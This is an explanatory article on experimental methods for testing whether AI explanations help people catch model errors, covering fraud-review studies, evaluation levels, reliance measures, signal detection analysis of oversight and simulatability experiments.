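# Testing on people whether explanations help them supervise AI decisions

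## What does it mean to test an explanation on people?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to produce information about why a model gave a particular output. Developers use that information to debug models, and companies hope it will make customers trust the models. Another hope is that people who see the reasons behind an output can notice when it is wrong. Whether they do depends on the people as much as on the model, so researchers run experiments in which participants work with an AI system, some with explanations and some without. An explanation here means any information, shown to a person alongside an output, about why the model gave it.

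Fraud review at an online shop shows all the parts of such an experiment. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the routine at one large merchant. A model gives every card transaction a risk score from 0 to 1000. With some exceptions, the system automatically approves transactions that score under 500 and declines those above 617, and a fraud analyst reviews those in between. The analyst's screen shows the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, the card's history, and the score. It may also show an explanation, which lists the six pieces of information that moved the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The analyst approves the purchase, rejects it, or escalates it to a senior colleague, who is much more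 likely to decide correctly but takes far longer.

Suppose the score is 560, and the red lines are a new account, an expensive phone and a shipping address far from the billing address. A new customer who buys a present for a relative would produce the same red lines. The analyst learns from the list what moved the score, but still has to judge whether those reasons justify trusting it in this case.

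The experiment has five parts: a case (the transaction), an AI output (the score), an explanation (the coloured list), an action by the person (approve, reject or escalate) and a truth to mark the action against (whether the purchase was fraudulent). The truth comes from the merchant's past transactions, because the company already knows how they turned out. Most studies of explanations have these five parts in some form, and it helps to check what a given study uses for each. In quite a few, the action is filling in a questionnaire.

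### The kinds of explanation

The coloured list is a feature attribution. A feature is a single input to the model, such as the time since the card's last purchase, and its attribution is a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. LIME and SHAP are two of the most common tools for computing these numbers. Both give the user a list of features paired with their contributions. In an earlier experiment with the same merchant, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021, *How can I choose an explainer?*) sorted the pairs by size for display, kept the top six, put the feature names into plain language and turned seconds into days. For pictures, the usual equivalent is a heat map over the image.

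Two tools can give quite different lists for the same score. The fraud model had 111 features available. Across the transactions in their experiment, Jesus and colleagues found that LIME's lists used only 34 of them, while SHAP's used 89. One feature appeared in almost 90% of LIME's lists, so an analyst using LIME reads much the same list again and again. Every explanation of an output comes from a particular tool, so a result for LIME may not hold for SHAP.

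Another kind of explanation shows the person similar examples, which are other cases from the data with outcomes like the one the model predicted, to compare with the case at hand. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) lists these alongside counterfactual explanations, which show a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the fraud case, a counterfactual explanation might be that the score would have been 480 if the two addresses had matched.

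The explanations most chatbot users will recognise are written reasons, a few sentences on why the answer is what it is. Language models can write them about their own output or about another system's. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested the second kind. Participants viewed visual explanations of a model's decisions, with or without text from a language model, and rated how well they felt they understood and how far they trusted the system. Both ratings were higher with the text, and the gain in felt understanding accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust (an indirect effect of 0.239 out of a total of 0.255). People can feel that they understand an output even when it is wrong, so these ratings of opinion don't show whether anyone would have caught a mistake.

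A critique is a written list of possible problems with an output, such as a gap in a proof or a quotation that isn't in the source. Part of the person's job is then to check whether those problems are real. A trace is the record of reasoning and actions that a model or agent shows to the person checking it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by running commands and editing files. Traces can be very long, so the reader has to choose which parts to read.

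*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) counts the reasoning a language model writes before its answer as an explanation method, along with attributions and counterfactuals. It also holds that in most cases an explanation needs to be faithful, meaning it matches what the model actually does. Fluent written reasoning can be unfaithful without looking any worse to the reader.

### Three levels of evaluation

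In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced the standard way to sort tests of explanations. They objected that researchers mostly judged explanations by whether they looked reasonable, which gave no way to compare two methods that both did. They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and what those people do.

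At the most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, professionals do their own job with the explanations. For example, fraud analysts review real transactions, or doctors diagnose patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shortened version of the task, as long as the participants are experts. Such a test directly measures whether the explanations serve their purpose, and success in it is strong evidence. But it requires experts' time, and Jesus and colleagues had only three professional analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same three. Three people are too few to split sensibly into groups, so Amarasinghe and colleagues had to randomise the transactions instead. It's also hard to know how well three analysts at one merchant represent the profession.

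Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people doing a simplified task, and the people can be anyone. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, recruited 300 participants for $4 each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The median participant finished the trials in 18 minutes. At that price a researcher can afford proper control groups. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level of evaluation for general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best when they are short of time. Participants may choose between two explanations, or they may take a simulation test, in which they try to predict the model's behaviour. Any such task is a proxy for the one the explanation is meant for. The test can only show how people do on the proxy task, so anyone applying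 the result to the original task has to argue that the proxy kept what matters about it.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A program scores the explanation by some formal property, such as how few features it uses or how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour. This costs little, needs no ethics approval and suits methods that aren't ready to be tested on people. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the property a reasonable measure only once somebody has shown, with people, that explanations with that property are useful. For example, before treating a shorter list of features as a better explanation, researchers need to test with analysts whether shorter lists help them.

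In the fraud case, a test at the first level has analysts work through transactions from the review band. At the second level, online workers might guess from the red and green lines whether the score is above 600. The third level needs only a computer, which checks whether the six features account for most of the score.

Most explainability research doesn't test explanations on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 56% of them the authors claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a check sample of only 25 answers. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower share,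 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. That is probably an undercount, because they looked for human studies only among papers with certain phrases, such as "user evaluation", in the title or abstract. They would have missed papers that mentioned a user study only in the main text. Still, they point out that even if their search missed nine in ten papers with human studies, the share would be only 7%.

Perhaps more worrying, Suh and colleagues found that many of the tests in the 128 papers consisted of asking participants whether the method was explainable, yes or no, or of comparing it with an obviously bad alternative. Students often stood in for the pilots, doctors or security experts who were supposed to use the method, and 13 papers did not report how many participants they had.

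Researchers still use Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme widely, though often in a reduced form. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a common version with two classes, evaluation with people and evaluation without. This version puts a fraud analyst at work in the same class as an online worker guessing scores, and the distinction between them seems worth keeping.

### Compared with what?

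Suppose analysts who see the score and the coloured list make better decisions than analysts who see neither. The list may have helped. It's also possible that only the score helped, and that the list had no effect or made decisions worse by less than the score improved them. To distinguish these possibilities, the experiment needs another group that sees the same score without the list.

Researchers have left the group that sees the AI's output without explanations out of prominent studies. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthesiologists used records of past operations to judge the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. The doctors did better with an AI system that explained its warnings than with their own knowledge alone. This is good evidence that the system helped, but, as Amarasinghe and colleagues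 say, it is no evidence that the explanations did, because no doctor saw the warnings without them.

Alufaisan and colleagues assigned a third of their participants to work without AI, a third to see an AI's prediction, and a third to see the prediction with a short if-then rule explaining it. Participants read short descriptions of people and judged whether each person had a high income or, in a second dataset, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. On the income data, both groups with AI were more accurate than the group without it, and the difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Without the prediction-only group, the study would have shown only that people given predictions and explanations were more accurate than people without AI (p < 0.001), and most readers would have credited the explanations. On the reoffending data, there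 were no significant differences between the groups. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small benefit from the rules.

Pooled experiments show a much larger gain when people who get AI with explanations are compared with people working alone than when they are compared with people who get the same kind of AI support without explanations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that average performance with AI and explanations was 0.59 standard deviations higher than that of people working alone. It was only 0.07 higher than that of people with AI but no explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.15 to 0.30, which is compatible with a modest benefit or slight harm. This second comparison used 11 experimental treatments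 and 999 observations. Haag's newer analysis includes 7,706 participants for the same comparison and finds a small but positive average gain from adding explanations. Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller than that average.

The quantity of interest is therefore a difference. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls it the behavioural value of an explanation: people's average accuracy with the explanation minus their average accuracy without it. To isolate the explanation, the AI output has to be on the screen both times:

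value of the explanation = accuracy(case + output + explanation) − accuracy(case + output)

Accuracy lumps together two mistakes, accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one, and it takes other measures to pull them apart.

Even if people do better with explanations, the content may not be the reason, because an extra box on the screen might make them slow down and think, whatever is in it. To check for this, some researchers add a group that sees placebo explanations, which have random or irrelevant content. Amarasinghe and colleagues used both kinds. Some of the lists they showed analysts contained features picked at random, and others contained facts with no plausible bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. If real explanations help because of their content, people should do better with them than with placebos.

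### Deciding and supervising

In most of these experiments, a person makes a decision about a case with advice from an AI system. This is called decision support. In a recent example, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants worked on a shift plan and could accept or reject the AI's suggestions. Explanations drew their gaze away from the plan but did not significantly change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they were. The participants were responsible for the plan throughout and could have judged it without the AI. The fraud analyst is in the same position, deciding whether a purchase is honest with the score as one more clue.

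In a supervision task, the AI does the work and a person checks it, with the power to accept, reject, correct, escalate or stop the work. For example, a software engineer asks an agent to fix a fault in a program, and the agent returns a set of changed files and a trace of what it did. The agent has already decided how to repair the fault, so the engineer decides only whether the repair is good enough to keep.

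This setting has the same five parts as the fraud study. The case is the request, the output is the changed code, and the explanation is the trace. The engineer's action is to accept the change, send it back, fix it by hand, ask a colleague or halt the agent. The truth is whether the program now does what the engineer asked for and still does everything it did before.

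## How can a study tell error detection from general trust?

An engineer who reviews an agent's change to a program can mistakenly keep a change that doesn't work or send back one that does. Ignoring other options, such as fixing the code by hand, a review has four possible outcomes, because the engineer either keeps the change or sends it back, and the change either works or doesn't.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
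|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (error caught) |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one counts as appropriate reliance, but a person can often do this without judging the output. If the agent is right nine times in ten, an engineer who accepts every change unread counts as relying on it appropriately 90% of the time. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore define appropriate reliance more strictly, as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

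A study has to report both rows of the table to detect that ability. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 peer-reviewed papers since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, so at least five reported the first without the second. In those five, a warning label that made people reject all of the AI's advice would appear to eliminate overreliance. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decisions, which combines accepting correct advice with rejecting wrong advice. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched their answer after seeing its advice. Both tend to rise when people trust the AI more, whether or not it is right. The wider literature is probably worse, because the review excluded studies that used only measures like these.

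### Answering before seeing the advice

In 20 of the 22 studies, participants answered each question on their own, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. Researchers call this the judge-advisor design, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. The first answer shows what the person thought before the AI could influence them. For example, if a doctor's final diagnosis matches the AI's wrong one, it counts as overreliance in the two-by-two table, but she may have made the same mistake before she saw the AI's diagnosis.

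Researchers learn most about the advice from cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at the start.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two rates based on these cases. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Nearly half of the reviewed studies use these rates.

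Both rates exclude cases in which the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. That makes sense for studying how advice influences people, but a study of supervision has to count those cases, because a supervisor who would have made the AI's mistake herself still fails to catch it.

Researchers can also reveal the AI's help in stages. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either a heat map or written reasons from a language model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when the answer appeared (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations seem to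 have made people more confident without making them more accurate. However, everyone saw an explanation at the last stage, so a third look at the puzzle might have raised confidence by itself.

Asking for an answer first also changes the task. Participants have to work through the problem, which gives them something to compare the advice with, and they may want to stick to their first answer. In the same experiment, each extra point of confidence in the first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI. The engineer in the agent example has no first answer, and writing the repair herself before reading the agent's would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Results from the judge-advisor design therefore come from people who have thought about the case more than many supervisors will have.

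### Sensitivity and threshold

Researchers can use signal detection theory to analyse accept-or-reject decisions when the reviewer gives no first answer. Psychologists have used it since the 1950s to study how people decide on uncertain evidence, such as whether they heard a faint tone. Applied to reviewing, the idea is that each output raises some amount of doubt in the reviewer. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average, but some of them look fine and some right ones look odd. The reviewer rejects any output that raises doubt above a certain threshold.

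The results of the reviews depend on the reviewer's sensitivity and rejection threshold. Sensitivity is how much more the reviewer doubts wrong outputs than right ones, on average. The rejection threshold is how much doubt the reviewer needs before rejecting an output. A reviewer who comes to trust the AI more in general will raise the threshold, but may be no better or worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

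To estimate the two, researchers need the hit rate H, which is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Sensitivity (d', read "d prime") and threshold (c) are then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. A fifth lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations under the middle, so z(0.2) is −0.84. If d' is 0, the person rejects right and wrong outputs equally often. If c is 0, the threshold is midway between the average doubt for right outputs and the average for wrong ones. A higher c means the person needs more doubt before rejecting.

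The sign of c depends on what the researchers count as a hit, so that definition is worth checking in each paper. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a hit is the rejection of an error, as it is here, and a negative c means a readiness to reject. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means a readiness to accept.

Here is an invented example. Reviewers check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. One group works without explanations and the other with them.

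| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | 50 | 30 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 900) | 180 | 72 |
| Accuracy | 77.0% | 85.8% |
| Hit rate H | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Sensitivity d' | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Threshold c | 0.42 | 0.96 |

The group without explanations catches 50 errors and accepts 720 right outputs, so 770 of its 1,000 decisions are correct. The group with explanations catches 30 errors and accepts 828 right outputs, so 858 are correct. Without explanations, z(H) = 0 and z(F) = −0.84, so d' = 0 + 0.84 = 0.84 and c = 0.84/2 = 0.42. With explanations, z(H) = −0.52 and z(F) = −1.41, so d' = 0.88 and c = 0.96 (calculated from unrounded values).

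The explanations raised accuracy mainly because reviewers rejected fewer outputs, both right and wrong. Reviewers caught 30 errors instead of 50, and their sensitivity hardly changed. If the group without explanations had rejected less until it also caught only 30 errors, then at its old sensitivity it would have rejected about 77 right outputs. The group with explanations rejected 72. The higher threshold for rejecting therefore accounts for about 103 of the 108 false alarms that disappeared, and better judgment for about five.

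Even those five could be due to chance. If every judgment is independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d' runs from about −0.35 to +0.43. The interval is that wide mainly because only 100 wrong outputs were available to estimate H. A study needs more outputs when errors are rarer.

Accuracy rose because nine in ten outputs were right, so accepting more of them added more correct decisions than wrong ones. A reviewer who accepted all 1,000 would score 90%, better than either group, without catching any errors. More generally, under the model in *Beyond AI advice*, accepting more advice raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person and can lower it when the person is more accurate.

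### What a missed error costs

Which group did better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed error cost k. The total cost of a group's mistakes is then:

cost = k × missed errors + false alarms

The total is 50k + 180 without explanations and 70k + 72 with them. The explanations prevent 108 false alarms but add 20 missed errors, so the totals are equal when k is 108/20, or 5.4. The explanations are better if a missed error is twice as bad as a false alarm (212 against 280) and worse if it is ten times as bad (772 against 680).

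The best threshold also depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject a right output. If it is k times as bad, and there are r right outputs for every wrong one (nine in the example), the best threshold under the theory's usual assumptions is c = ln(r/k)/d', where ln is the natural logarithm. Scoring by plain accuracy sets k to 1. For a reviewer with a d' of 0.84, the best c is then 2.6, at which she would reject only two or three outputs in a thousand. With k at 9, the best c is 0, and she would catch about two thirds of the errors while rejecting about a third of the right outputs. When errors are rare, scoring supervisors by accuracy therefore rewards them for hardly ever intervening.

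Amarasinghe and colleagues, who studied the fraud analysts, could state costs in dollars. In other studies, researchers have to choose k, preferably before seeing the results, and it seems sensible to report the outcome for several values. Comparing reviewers with an ideally rational one requires the same costs.

### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that human oversight can reduce the risks of AI only if overseers reliably detect errors, and they propose using signal detection to study whether they do. They discuss how features of the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity, the threshold, or both. For example, a clearer display might raise sensitivity, while requiring a written justification for every rejection would more likely raise the threshold. A manager who saw only that rejections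 had fallen couldn't tell whether reviewers had become worse at spotting errors or just more reluctant to report them.

Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, so researchers have to choose a definition of fairness before they can compute a hit rate for unfairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that there are several definitions of fairness, which no system can satisfy all at once. A reviewer might therefore have a high d' under one definition and a low d' under another.

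The same paper discusses using these measures for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has heard about the tendency to overtrust AI. But finding out whether the overseer catches errors requires a test in which errors occur. Such tests are expensive and their results may not carry over to another workplace, so the three researchers suggest combining them with checklists. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that oversight also depends on whether the available interventions work.

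A few experiments have applied signal detection to people working with AI. In two online experiments, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) had participants check information that an AI had extracted. The information participants received beforehand and how the screen presented the material both significantly affected how well they detected errors.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked without AI, and others saw a recommendation from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. But people who saw a recommendation had a lower threshold for saying the theme was there. Their threshold was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation and uncertainty cues.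 People who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people without AI.

This is good evidence that an interface can move a threshold while accuracy stays about the same. It isn't direct evidence about overreliance, because a hit in this study means finding a theme that is really there, not catching an AI error. Each person also judged only ten sets in training and ten in the test, which is very few for estimating d'.

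Better judgment can sometimes be seen without computing d'. Moving the threshold for accepting an output reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so people who accept more right outputs and also correct more wrong ones must have become better at telling them apart. Cohen and colleagues found this in a further experiment with 80 people and logic questions from the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and rejected it and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. For people who also saw reasons written by a language model, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports the same test statistic for the correction rates as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Still, the gain in accuracy was large, from 48.5% to 72.5%.

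### Confidence, trust ratings and time

Studies often ask people how much they trust the AI. In the law school experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 5 with the language model's reasons, 3.80 with reasons written by experts and 4.00 with the AI's probabilities for each answer. These differences were not statistically significant, although accuracy in the same three groups was 72.5%, 55.5% and 47.0%. With groups this small, a real difference in trust could easily go unnoticed. But the groups also ranked differently on trust and accuracy, since people trusted the probabilities slightly more than the experts' reasons but were less accurate with them. Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Ratings are still useful for predicting whether people will use a system.

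Outsiders can also trust an AI more because a human oversees it, even if that human doesn't catch its errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a popular article, describes strong evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces the risks.

Researchers can learn more from a reviewer's confidence in each judgment than from a single rating of trust, because they can measure how well she detects errors at several thresholds. She might rate each output on a scale from "certainly right" to "certainly wrong". The researchers can then compute H and F as if she had rejected only the outputs rated "certainly wrong", then as if she had also rejected those rated "probably wrong", and so on. Plotting H against F gives a curve that shows how many errors she would catch at each rate of false alarms. If the curve with explanations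 is everywhere above the curve without them, the explanations improved her judgment, whatever threshold she used.

Calibration is the match between confidence and results. A reviewer is well calibrated if, of the outputs she is 80% sure are right, about 80% are right. Calibration matters when colleagues use her confidence to decide what to check again. However, in the example with 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who was 90% sure of every output would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell which were wrong.

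A study can also measure how long people take to check each decision. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, with no significant difference in accuracy. A longer review can mean that someone is thinking harder or that the display is confusing, so time is hard to interpret without H and F. With all three, a study can report errors caught per hour of work, which is probably what an employer with many outputs to review wants to know.

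### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas require that every output is either right or wrong. But an agent's code change may repair the intended fault and break something else, and a ten-page summary may contain one false date. If a reviewer rejects the summary because she dislikes its tone, the study counts a hit even though she never noticed the date. Researchers can partly address this by asking reviewers to point to the error or by scoring each claim separately, but then they have to decide how to divide the output into claims and how serious each error is. For much of what language models write, there is no agreed correct answer to score the review against. Raees and Papangelis list this among the gaps in the field, since most of the measures they found come from tasks with fixed answers.

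The formulas also assume that doubt varies as much among wrong outputs as among right ones. But some errors are obvious to the reviewer and others are invisible, so doubt may well vary more among the wrong outputs. If it does, d' can change even when only the threshold has moved. For this reason alone, a shift from 0.84 to 0.88 would mean little, and the curve from confidence ratings is a safer measure.

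If a reviewer catches every error (H = 1) or never raises a false alarm (F = 0), that rate's z-score is not finite. Researchers usually replace such rates with slightly less extreme ones, which can noticeably change the result in short experiments. Thresholds can also drift during a study. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their thresholds between training and test, so one average c for the whole session would have hidden the change.

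Finally, the engineer has five options rather than two, so a single threshold doesn't describe the choice. A study can count everything except acceptance as a rejection, but then an engineer who sends every change to a colleague has a hit rate of 100%.

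## Do explanations help people predict a model, and does that help them catch its errors?

Many experiments on explanations ask participants to predict what a model will output, rather than to accept or reject its decisions. Researchers compare the accuracy of these predictions with and without explanations, and call a model simulatable if people can predict it well. The test is attractive because it always has a right answer, which researchers can find by running the model. Finding out whether a defendant reoffends, by contrast, may take two years. Researchers hope that people who can predict a model understand it, and that people who understand it will notice when it goes wrong.

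The test has two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. With the fraud model, people in a forward test might predict whether a transaction will score above 600. In a counterfactual test, they might see a transaction that scored 560 and predict whether the score would fall if the buyer's account were a year older.

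### Isolating the effect of the explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions with people as the predictors. They used a text model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and a tabular model that uses a row of facts from a table to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They tested five kinds of explanation. LIME lists influential features with weights. Anchor gives a rule, such as "if this word is present, the output will almost certainly be positive". The prototype method shows the stored example that the model scores as most similar to the input. The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The fifth kind is a composite display that combines the other four.

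The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. Without looking back at those examples, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with an explanation of each output.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again, still without explanations of those inputs.

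The effect of the explanations is accuracy in phase 4 minus accuracy in phase 2. In the counterfactual test, participants saw each original input with its correct answer and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. They then repeated the task with explanations of the original outputs.

Several details of the design stop people from scoring well without understanding the model. For example, participants never saw an explanation of the output they had to predict. LIME's display includes an estimate of the model's output, which participants could have copied. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same inputs for explanations and predictions.

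The first round of predictions matters because people learn something about a model just from examples of what it does. Before seeing any explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on text and 70.7% on tabular data, where guessing would give 50%. Without this baseline, researchers might have attributed all of the accuracy above 50% to the explanations.

Participants also had to answer every item. An Anchor rule applies only to inputs that meet its condition, so if people could skip the rest, they could get a perfect score with a rule that covered one input in twenty, even if they learned nothing about the other nineteen.

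Participants who know the correct answers can often predict a model's output without understanding the model. If the model is right on 85% of inputs, someone who always gives the correct answer will match its output 85% of the time, and more often if the model is more accurate. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, in equal numbers for each class. Someone who always gives the correct answer then scores 50%, no better than chance. In the counterfactual test, the model's output stayed the same for half of the altered inputs, so repeating the original output didn't help either.

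No group went through the second round without explanations, so any improvement could be partly due to practice. But several methods produced almost no improvement, which suggests that practice alone did little.

### Few clear gains

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took a second test with different data and a different explanation method. After exclusions, 39 tests remained, with 1,103 forward and 1,063 counterfactual responses. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The text and tabular columns combine both versions of the test, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine both kinds of data.

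| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals from about 2 to 20 points for LIME on tabular data and from 1 to 18 for prototypes on counterfactual items. Both could still be false positives, because twenty comparisons at the 5% level produce one on average if no explanation has any effect, and neither result (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032) would remain significant after a simple correction for multiple comparisons. The intervals for the other methods are also wide enough to include useful gains. The experiment is therefore more useful for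 learning how to run such a test than for choosing an explanation.

One of the failures shows why an accurate account of one output may not help with the next. The text model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version had "teary" for "bittersweet", "vibrant" for "rich" and "devoid" for "human", and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME's list did include the three words that changed, but with such small weights that nobody would have expected the output to flip. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after people saw explanations. (The sentence is also one that no reviewer would write, a common problem when a program generates the alterations.)

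Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped people predict the system. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tabular data was similar. The composite display was among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

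Prototypes seemed to help in one version of the test but not the other, and later work suggests a possible reason. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) ran the tests first on simulated users, which were small decision trees, and then on people. Faithfulness was important for forward simulation. For counterfactual simulation, it was more important that explanations were robust, meaning that they changed little between similar inputs. For example, a loan model's approvals might generally rise with credit score but fall over a few short ranges. An explanation that reports the fall at one applicant's score is accurate there, but it may wrongly suggest that twenty more points would hurt that applicant's chances. A good result in one version of the test is therefore weak evidence about the other.

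People also find a model harder to predict when its calculation is longer, even if they can see all of it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of models that researchers usually regard as interpretable. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

### Letting people experiment

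Participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test complained that they couldn't remember what they had learned from the examples. They also couldn't test a hunch. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) addressed both problems in a study with 173 online workers. The study used two models that labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a simple linear model that adds up a weight for each word, and the other was based on BERT, an early language model from Google.

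In the training rounds, participants guessed the model's label for a review and then saw the label and the model's confidence. Most groups also saw highlights on the words that mattered most. Participants then had three minutes to rewrite the review so that the model became less confident, without changing what the reviewer had experienced. The output and highlights updated as they typed. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so participants didn't have to remember much for long. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, and each saw the model's output for about 225 different texts over the 90-minute session.

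Participants still predicted the model poorly. For BERT, people without explanations guessed right 57.1% of the time, and the groups with explanations ranged from 55.7% to 60.5%. For the linear model, people guessed right 53.1% of the time without explanations and 54.5% with them. None of the differences was statistically significant. Participants also couldn't rely much on their own judgment of whether a review was fake, because people can tell fake hotel reviews from real ones only about 60% of the time. Every group could edit, so the study can't show whether editing itself helps.

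Some explanations did help people change the model's output. The group that did best saw highlights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and the 20 words that the linear model most associated with each label. In the test rounds, with neither shown, this group flipped BERT's label on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had never had explanations. But the group that did best at this guessed BERT's labels no better than anyone else. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations, such as which words push a review towards "fake", without knowing how all the words in a review combine. If so, a simulation test can miss knowledge that would help people find a model's weak points.

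### Predicting language models from their own explanations

When a language model explains an answer in writing, a reader will naturally apply its reasons to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether the model's other answers fit those reasons. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

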